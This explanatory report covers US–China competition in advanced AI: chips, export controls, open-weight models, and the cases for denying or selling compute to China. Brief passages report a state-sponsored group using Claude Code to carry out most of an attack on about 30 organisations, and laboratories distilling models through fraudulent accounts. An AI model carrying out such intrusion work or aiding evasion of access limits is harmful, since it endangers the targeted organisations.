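# US–China competition over advanced AI, and whether access to it could be shared

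## Chips, model weights and the two countries' AI industries

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence, and each fears what the other would do with a lead. In *2028* (2026), the American developer Anthropic warned that Chinese leadership in AI would let the Communist Party automate repression and strengthen its army. In *China Focus* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, objected to the American habit of keeping the best technology proprietary, arguing that this lets a few companies and nations monopolise AI's benefits and risks. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic competes with Chinese firms and Xinhua speaks for the Chinese government.

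Most of the disputed policies each affect one stage of the AI supply chain, which runs from chip factories to the people who use AI models.

### From chip to user

The chain starts with compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips that do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its 2022 release. A single chip at full load draws about as much power as a countertop microwave. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

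Very few companies can make such a chip. Designers such as Nvidia send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) divides the product into three parts. The logic die does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores data and feeds it to the logic die at high speed. Packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC makes the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the memory. All four companies depend on specialized manufacturing equipment. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most complex piece, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which etches features smaller than a virus onto silicon.

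A shortage of any one part can hold up the whole chip. Packaging was the scarce part in late 2024. Memory became the bottleneck in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of what the four big American chip designers spent on components.

A government that wants to keep compute from a rival can therefore act at several points, and Washington has used most of them. Its export controls, rules that require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad, cover chipmaking equipment, logic dies and HBM, and since October 2022 advanced AI chips in general. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Several allies also control equipment, which matters because ASML is Dutch. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks,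 worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers before new American controls effectively closed that market. In April 2025 Washington extended its controls to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, and partly loosened them later that year.

Remote access means renting the use of chips in a data centre in another country. In May 2026 Anthropic cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia, on chips that the United States bars from export to China. American law at the time covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed that gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

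A large language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers called weights, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Developers use compute to run a training algorithm, which processes vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts the billions or trillions of weights until the model predicts text well. They then add a stage called post-training, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm reinforces whatever worked.

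Post-training can change a model a great deal. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses the same base but had substantially more compute put into post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 13% to 67%, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

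Training a model produces a set of files, called weights. Anyone with these files and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it again. A state can forbid its companies to publish weights, encourage them to do so, or train a model itself and give it away. No state can recall weights after publication, because by then copies are on machines in many countries.

Running a model for users, called inference, also requires chips for as long as people use it. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. It published the model's weights later that month. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that releasing weights lets a company short of chips draw on hardware that other firms have already bought, since they can host the model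 too.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private and sells only access can refuse customers, and a government can order it to. Distillation can partly get around such a refusal by training one model on the outputs of another, so that the first gains some of the second's abilities. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models.

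Recursive self-improvement, a term common in debates about how much a lead is worth, means AI helping to build its successors. It is called "full" when the work needs no human. Anthropic expects it to compound an advantage in compute, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, and better models will increasingly design those experiments.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

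Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model as of December 2026, is a closed model, which means Anthropic keeps the weights. Customers send requests through an app or a program, and the model runs on servers they don't control. This lets Anthropic watch for misuse, raise the price, or cut off a customer or a whole country.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model. Moonshot put its weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in early November 2026. Anyone may download, run and alter them, but running the model takes a lot of memory. It has 2.8 trillion weights, about 104 billion of them active at any one step, according to *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). At four bits each, a compact format now in common use, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a user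 needs five such chips just to hold the model, and more to serve many people at once.

Smaller open-weight models need less hardware but perform worse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best models that fit on different hardware, using a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best model that ran on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that ran on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

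"Open source" is, or should be, a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which publishes a formal definition of open-source AI, requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Apertus 1.5 is the clearest current example. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on 24 July 2026. The centre's announcement, CSCS (2026), describes training data, code and a development process that outsiders can inspect. Models this open are rare and, so far, small. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that published the information about training data that the definition requires. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page lists sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights, so the larger version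 is a fortieth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Public debate often confuses "open source" with "open-weight". Xi Jinping, China's president, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, but the Chinese models that made the news there were open-weight. The Communist Party newspaper People's Daily explains in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that "open source" in AI mostly refers to open weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi can run it on a machine with no internet connection, which keeps every conversation private, but cannot find out what went into its training. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

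Licences differ too, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the openness of a release as a matter of degree. The Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under terms that allow almost any use.

### Who makes what

As of December 2026, the strongest models are American and closed: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by some months on most measures. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that draws on real users' tasks. It did better on the Artificial Analysis index, scoring 55 against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

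American companies also publish model weights. Meta did much to popularise the practice with Llama in 2023. OpenAI and Google offer open-weight families but keep their most capable systems closed, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab released an open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. But by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

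Five Chinese laboratories matter most here. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, is the best known abroad. Its R1 model startled investors in January 2025, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock-market history. Alibaba, a technology giant with a large cloud business, develops the Qwen models. As of March 2026, other developers had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined, according to figures cited by Xinhua. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. MiniMax works on video and sound as well as text. Its H3 model generates video clips of up to 15 seconds with their own audio (Liu 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*). Other Chinese developers include Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi.

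Many of these laboratories design their models for limited compute. Meinhardt and colleagues found that they favour "mixture of experts" designs, which save compute in training and in use by running only part of the model at each step. This lets Kimi have 2.8 trillion weights while using about 4% of them at a time. American controls are only one reason to save compute, since doing so lowers costs for everybody.

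The United States leads in chips, although China leads in model downloads. According to Epoch AI's figures, by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips and supplied more than 66% of the computing capacity in use worldwide. Google came second with its TPUs, most of which it keeps for its own data centres, and Amazon and AMD had smaller shares. China's main chip designer is Huawei, which also trains its own models. American controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, so it builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, and Chinese laboratories have far less compute than their American rivals.

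### Four positions

Advocates of denial, including Anthropic, want tighter limits on China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment, rented compute and American models, so that democracies keep a long lead. Advocates of sales want American companies to supply the world, including China, so that other countries build on American technology and keep depending on it. Some people fear a closed monopoly more than they fear Beijing, and hope China or another state will keep publishing strong models that anyone can run. Advocates of negotiation want Washington and Beijing to agree to limit the most dangerous development, with some way for each to check that the other is complying.

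## The case for denying China computing power

Advocates of denial believe that whoever controls the supply of AI chips can largely decide who builds the most powerful AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued this in essays since January 2025. Two others took the case to the US Senate: Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, in December 2025, and David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in June 2026. Their reasoning for tighter limits runs roughly as follows:

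1. Developers with more compute build better models.
2. The United States and its allies make the best chips, and China cannot yet replace them.
3. A lead in compute grows once AI does much of the work of AI research.
4. The country with the best AI gains a military and intelligence advantage, and sets norms that others follow.
5. The Chinese Communist Party would use a lead for repression.

### Why chips

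The low cost of DeepSeek's R1 raised doubts about how much chips mattered. About a week after the model's release, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they still mattered. He started from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An innovation that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million, but smarter models are so valuable that companies spend at least as much as before and train a better one. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek's low costs roughly fit the trend. He expected companies in both countries to adopt DeepSeek's methods soon, so those with more chips would still have an advantage.

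Amodei estimated that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that it would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion. If China got millions of chips, both it and America would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If China couldn't get them, America and its allies would have the technology to themselves, at least for a while.

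AI needs more than chips, and China has plenty of the other things it needs. In his testimony *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) granted that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what America added. China also has a deep pool of engineers and an industrial base more than twice the size of America's. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Washington can restrict that access by refusing export licences, but it can't take away China's engineers or power stations.

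Estimates of the chip gap vary, but all are large. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cited a forecast that America would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Anthropic cited an analysis that put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures count only what China makes, not what it buys, rents or smuggles, so they overstate the gap in the compute its laboratories can use. Anthropic cited a much lower figure for that gap, about 11 to 1, which would hold only if Washington tightens its controls.

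### What a lead would be worth

In June 2026 Amodei asked readers to picture a country of 100 million geniuses inside a data centre, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, and so on. He wrote that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Anthropic's more concrete example is Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more of the browser's security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it.

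Chhabra told senators that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This is good evidence that AI helps spies, but weaker evidence for chip controls, because the attackers used an American model and a shortage of chips in China would not have stopped them. It better supports Chhabra's separate proposal to restrict Chinese access to American models.

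Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei feared that AI would remove this limit on repression. A powerful system could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Feith called this "personalized state power," in which governments could use voice recordings, purchases and medical records to track or coerce particular people. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition with biometric data, and to China's export of such tools to other autocrats.

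### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability as AI changes its economy. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important.

In the scenario it favours, Washington closes the gaps in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. China doesn't match 2028's new capabilities until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules, and most of the world runs on American AI. In the other scenario, Washington does nothing more and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, offering cheap models that are good enough, and China's military hackers get into more foreign infrastructure.

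Anthropic wants the government to tighten limits on China and promote American AI abroad. Feith asked senators to pass six bills that address many of the same issues.

Anthropic writes that it "may be possible to lock in" the 12 to 24 months, but gives no calculation converting a ratio of chips into months. "Lock in" is also stronger than the view of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that denial could work for a few years at most, because China will eventually build its own chips. The consultancy Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 that strict enforcement would widen the compute gap to 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030, according to the firm's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the gap could be anywhere from 5 to 1 to 17 to 1, depending on how fast China's chipmakers expand.

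A temporary lead is valuable if the decisive years come soon. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that they will. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he noted that Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that Anthropic now expected it by 2028. His better point is that a model may take years to affect national power after it is built. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mostly through communications and logistics. If AI takes ten years, China has time to build a chip industry that no American rule can restrict. Ding also questions the more pessimistic scenario, in which America still has slightly better models but China gains by adopting AI faster. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, which doesn't suggest that China adopts software unusually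 quickly.

Events since May have weakened the complaint about timing. By September, Amodei was reporting that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. But his report is about how fast models improve, so it doesn't address Ding's doubt about how fast armies and companies change.

Amodei would refuse to sell the chips even if powerful AI were much further off. He argues that China is determined to make its own, so sales would only help it in the meantime. Feith responds similarly to the claim that controls push China into self-reliance, pointing out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls.

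### Time for caution

Denial also appeals to some people who care less about beating China than about building AI safely. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that democracies could not just stop developing AI, because authoritarian countries would continue. But he argued that denying those countries chips for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to develop AI more carefully. Rhodium Group describes the same reasoning about recursive self-improvement: if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need speed limits, America can accept them only if China slows down too.

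Suppose America is 18 months ahead of China. It can delay a new generation of models by a year, use the time to test and correct them, and still be six months ahead. With a six-month lead, the same delay would put it six months behind. So a bigger lead allows more caution, but each month of delay shortens the lead. America can't use the same 18 months both to make its models safe and to keep an overwhelming military advantage.

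Denial avoids this problem only if it slows China year after year, so that both countries move more slowly and the gap stays the same. Amodei expects something like that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that America could take that time without losing its lead.

Even if China fell far behind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be racing one another. Amodei accepts this and wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies. Without one, the companies might not use their lead over China to slow down. Many people who want the lead for its own sake would be happy with that, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to slowing down at all.

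### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains if they have fewer chips, and unlike Nvidia it loses no sales when Washington bans chip exports. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, accused Anthropic of commercial motives in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest of its own, but The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Western critics have also accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition.

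Anthropic replies that its policy costs it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, and Chhabra told senators that this put national security ahead of near-term profit. But he had also explained, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that such customers could build rival products on Claude, and that their heavy use made distillation harder to detect. Cutting them off therefore also protected Anthropic's business. The decision counts in the company's favour because it shows that Anthropic will sacrifice revenue now, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would argue against its long-term interest.

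Chhabra has another stake in the controls, since he coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council while it was expanding them. Feith also held a senior technology post on the council.

The claim that Chinese laboratories are short of compute doesn't depend on trusting any of these people. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reaches the same conclusion and attributes the shortage to both export controls and limited capital. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of it. The interested parties' trustworthiness matters more on the question of what America would do with a lead, where they mostly offer predictions.

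### Whether the leader would use its lead well

The argument that China would abuse a lead in AI leaves open whether America would use one well. Amodei partly concedes this by ranking democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those most likely to misuse powerful AI. His list also includes AI companies, which he admits is awkward for the head of one. Democracies normally rely on soldiers and officials who can refuse an unlawful order. AI tools need very few people to run them, so they could weaken that safeguard in America as well as in China.

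His answer is to arm democracies while also restraining them. He would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. He also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and admit other countries that reject AI-powered repression. These ideas are sensible, but America is already pursuing the lead in AI, while most of the restraints are still only proposals.

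People outside the coalition have less reason to be patient. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply to everyone. In the same post, he described joining a "cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

The argument about repression also has a gap, because the Communist Party doesn't need the world's best model to watch its own citizens. Amodei himself warns that evenly matched powers could each still repress their own people. A lead of 12 to 24 months would delay better surveillance tools in China by about that long. It could do more to limit the export of those tools and to protect other countries from Chinese pressure, so the case for denial is stronger as a defence of people in other countries than of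 the Chinese public.

### Whether denial makes the race worse

If Amodei's comparison of swordsmen and Marines is right, Chinese leaders who believe him have strong reason to prevent an American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China's commerce ministry has already condemned his September essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Ding adds that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if the two countries later want to use features built into chips to verify an agreement.

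Anthropic thinks a close race is more dangerous than a large American lead. When rivals are only months behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A large lead would relieve that pressure, deter aggression, and give Washington something to bargain with. Anthropic therefore claims that safety talks are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead.

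The theory is more mixed. Ding cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams race to build AI and keep their progress private. In that model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability and less dangerous at high ones. In talks, a country far behind might accept limits to avoid falling further back, or it might reject any agreement that keeps it in second place. Anthropic gives no example of a large technological lead producing the kind of cooperation it hopes for.

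In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Those steps came in September 2026, when export controls were in force and most estimates put America's lead at months rather than years. Modest cooperation was evidently possible despite chip controls and without a 12-month lead.

Some of the harm may come from the rhetoric that accompanies export controls. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about the controls but thought an aggressively adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes. A government could withhold chips without telling China that it intends to dominate the century.

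## The case for selling American AI to the world, China included

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it until November 2026, thinks withholding chips from China weakens America, though he doesn't want to sell China everything. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that America should always have the best chips, the most chips and the first chance to buy them. But he wanted Nvidia to compete for Chinese customers, because he thinks the company that supplies China's developers will end up supplying much of the world.

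David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a narrower version of the argument in July 2025, just after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier export rules. According to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), Sacks said that America was holding back its latest chips but could still blunt Huawei's efforts to gain global market share.

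### How sales are supposed to create dependence

A chip is of little use without software. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, lets developers write small programs called kernels that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, in parallel across the chip. Engineers tune these kernels to a particular chip's memory, speed and connections to other chips. A laboratory that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite or replace its kernels, find new bugs and retune everything while its competitors keep training models.

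Developers also build on each other's work. Huang says half the world's AI developers are in China. When they publish tools and open-weight models, a company in India or Africa that downloads them has a reason to buy the chips they run best on. If a ban pushes Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, that company has a reason to buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia. Huang told Patel that if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation."

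Selling more chips also lowers the cost of each one, because designing a chip costs about the same whether a company sells ten thousand or ten million, and factories waste fewer chips as they gain practice. Banning Nvidia's sales sends customers who would have preferred Nvidia to Huawei, and their money funds Huawei's next chip. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, argued that American exports slow Huawei by cutting its revenue, as Axios reported in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

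Some evidence fits this account. In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero (Fortune, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*, 2025). He told Patel that Huawei had since had a record year and that several Chinese chip companies had gone public. But demand for AI chips was rising fast everywhere, so Chinese chipmakers would probably have grown a lot even without the bans.

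Patel doubted that customers are so firmly attached. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese rivals caught up anyway. Huang replied that people can change car brands in a day, whereas moving software to a different kind of processor takes so much time and money that most people don't bother. That is plausible for a small company that wants a model to work straight away, but less so for DeepSeek or Alibaba, which have the engineers to run their models on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does. CUDA is therefore least likely to stop the Chinese laboratories that worry Washington most from switching.

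### The American national strategy

The Trump administration has adopted much of this view for the world at large. Krishnan told Axios that winning the race with China means getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share." He suggested measuring that share by how much text models process, though Axios pointed out that outsiders would struggle to count the Chinese part.

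The White House's *Fact Sheet* of June 2026 lists the three pillars of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy. Exports belong to the diplomacy pillar. An executive order that Trump signed in July 2025 created a programme in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete American "stack" of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. A country that buys the whole package has less reason to go to China for any part of it. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, so it did not propose unrestricted sales to China.

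The State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition that includes Japan and South Korea, in December 2025. Its members work together to secure the supply chain for AI, including the materials, factories and equipment needed.

In March 2026 Trump proposed a national framework for AI legislation. In May the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. In June Trump signed an order on innovation and cybersecurity, and a memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum directs agencies to buy from several vendors and to make sure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or alter an AI system that American troops rely on.

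Foreign governments might well want the same protection from their American suppliers. Washington reminded them of the risk in 2026, when it briefly curbed foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, defended the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Even if they are justified, such curbs make it harder to sell the American stack to governments that fear dependence.

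Few people in Washington object to selling AI to friendly countries, and neither does Anthropic. The disagreement is mostly about China. Amodei said at the same Axios event that sales to China are self-defeating because even older American chips help Chinese companies improve the models that compete with American ones.

### Beijing's refusal

Selling to China creates dependence only if Beijing lets Chinese customers buy, and so far it mostly hasn't. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Huang's interim successor, gave no reason. About 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

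Trump had agreed to H200 sales the previous December. Within days, Sacks said that China had worked out the American strategy and was rejecting the chip in favour of its own (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). Nvidia had sold none by late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Beijing later let some through. In August, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 chips Washington allowed each company.

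The same report described an arrangement that reverses Sacks's plan. Chinese regulators told companies that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border, and use them there. The companies would get American compute while Huawei kept its protected market on the mainland. Reuters reported that Beijing has also discussed making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips before they may import foreign ones. Under such a rule, Nvidia's sales would also lead to sales for Huawei.

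Huang can fairly answer that Beijing learned to behave this way from American policy. After Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again, any buyer would have looked for another supplier. But if he is right, lifting the controls now won't restore the trust that existed before them. Rhodium Group describes the sales camp as betting that China's dependence will give America leverage. Dependence gives leverage only if America might cut off the supply. Chinese leaders can see that too, so they would have reason to avoid dependence even if the controls were lifted.

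### What China gets from a sale

Chinese companies want the chips more than their government does. Executives at DeepSeek and Alibaba have complained of a shortage of compute, and Patel asked Huang why America should relieve it. Huang said Chinese companies buy from Nvidia because its chips are better. Patel replied that better chips provide more compute, which leads to better models. Huang first disagreed, saying the chips were better because they were easier to program. He then accepted that "of course we're going to send them compute," but asked why that mattered.

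Huang said that Anthropic trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, which China already has in abundance. He argued that China can also make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, since it has spare electricity and empty data centres, and that its researchers, who are among the best in the world, keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. If he is right, chip controls deprive America of a market without making China any less dangerous.

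This is hard to reconcile with the executives' complaints, or with Moonshot's decision to turn away new subscribers after it unveiled Kimi K3. Even if China has enough compute to train a model like Mythos eventually, more compute would let it finish sooner and run many more copies of it. Patel pointed out that Anthropic's head start gave American companies time to fix their software. Huang agreed that it would be "not good" if China reached the next such model first, but his remedy was for America to stay ahead and for researchers in both countries to agree on what not to use AI for.

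Selling China slightly outdated chips poses a dilemma. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, and Reuters reported that Huawei could match the H20 but not the H200. A chip no better than Huawei's won't win many of its customers, while a much better chip will win them but also give Chinese laboratories a good deal more compute.

Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough idea of how renting compute to Chinese companies would affect the compute gap between the US and China. Under strict enforcement of export controls, the gap is 12 to 1 in 2027 and shrinks to 5 to 1 by 2030 if China's chipmakers expand quickly. Under a more transactional policy that lets Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud providers, the gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 to 1 if China's chipmakers struggle, or 3 to 1 if they succeed.

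Suppose Huang is completely right that strict controls would make China's chipmakers succeed and access to American compute would make them struggle. The gap in 2030 would then be 5 to 1 under either policy, but strict controls would give America a much larger advantage in the years before. Supporters of sales still have two good replies. An American company can switch off compute that it rents out, which nobody in Washington can do to a Huawei data centre. A weaker Chinese chip industry would also benefit America more after 2030, when the scenarios end, though anyone who expects the decisive years to come before then should still prefer strict controls.

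### Money and motives

Nvidia's accounts show little need for Chinese revenue, although Huang's claim that American technology leadership depends on the Chinese market suggests otherwise. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, and it returned three times that amount to shareholders. An open Chinese market would bring in far more than $2.4 billion, but a shortage of money clearly doesn't limit Nvidia's research.

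Washington also takes a share of the revenue. The H200 arrangement included a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China. Axios had pointed out an inconsistency in an earlier version of this policy. If revenue helps Chinese chipmakers build faster, it should help American ones too, yet the White House was taking some of theirs.

American laboratories also complain of a shortage of compute, so a chip sold to China could mean one fewer for them. Nvidia told Reuters that licensed H200 sales would not affect its ability to supply American customers, and it planned to add production capacity for the chip. The sales may not affect its existing orders, but every H200 needs high-bandwidth memory, which is already scarce. The industry as a whole therefore probably can't supply China without leaving less for other buyers.

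Huang had a large personal interest in sales. He owned about 3.61% of Nvidia when he stepped down, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), a stake worth roughly $140 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called him an unreliable narrator promoting his own business. Huang accused the other side of something similar, telling Patel that the controls sacrifice a whole market "all for the benefit of one company." Both men have a point, but Huang's figures deserve particular caution. He told Patel in one conversation that China has enormous amounts of compute and that America has a hundred times more than anywhere else. Rhodium Group estimates the gap at about 6 to 1.

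### Critics who think denial harms everyone

People outside the chip industry also oppose denying China access. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, argues that the controls have cost chip and equipment companies hundreds of billions of dollars and provoked China into restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. It also argues that officials in Washington think only about what China might do with powerful AI in a war and ignore what AI could do for medicine or the climate, in China and elsewhere. Most Chinese AI companies, it says, are civilian.

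The essay gives no breakdown of its cost figure, and Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year with the controls in place. The point about civilian companies is true, but a civilian company's model can still help a spy. For example, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic, a civilian company.

The essay is more persuasive on the danger of war. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to use Taiwanese-made chips to build an AI that would give them a decisive advantage, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't, or attack data centres. Selling chips to China wouldn't remove that fear, since America would still be ahead, but it would give Chinese companies a reason to want TSMC's factories intact. This may be the best security argument for trade, and it doesn't depend on anyone being locked into CUDA.

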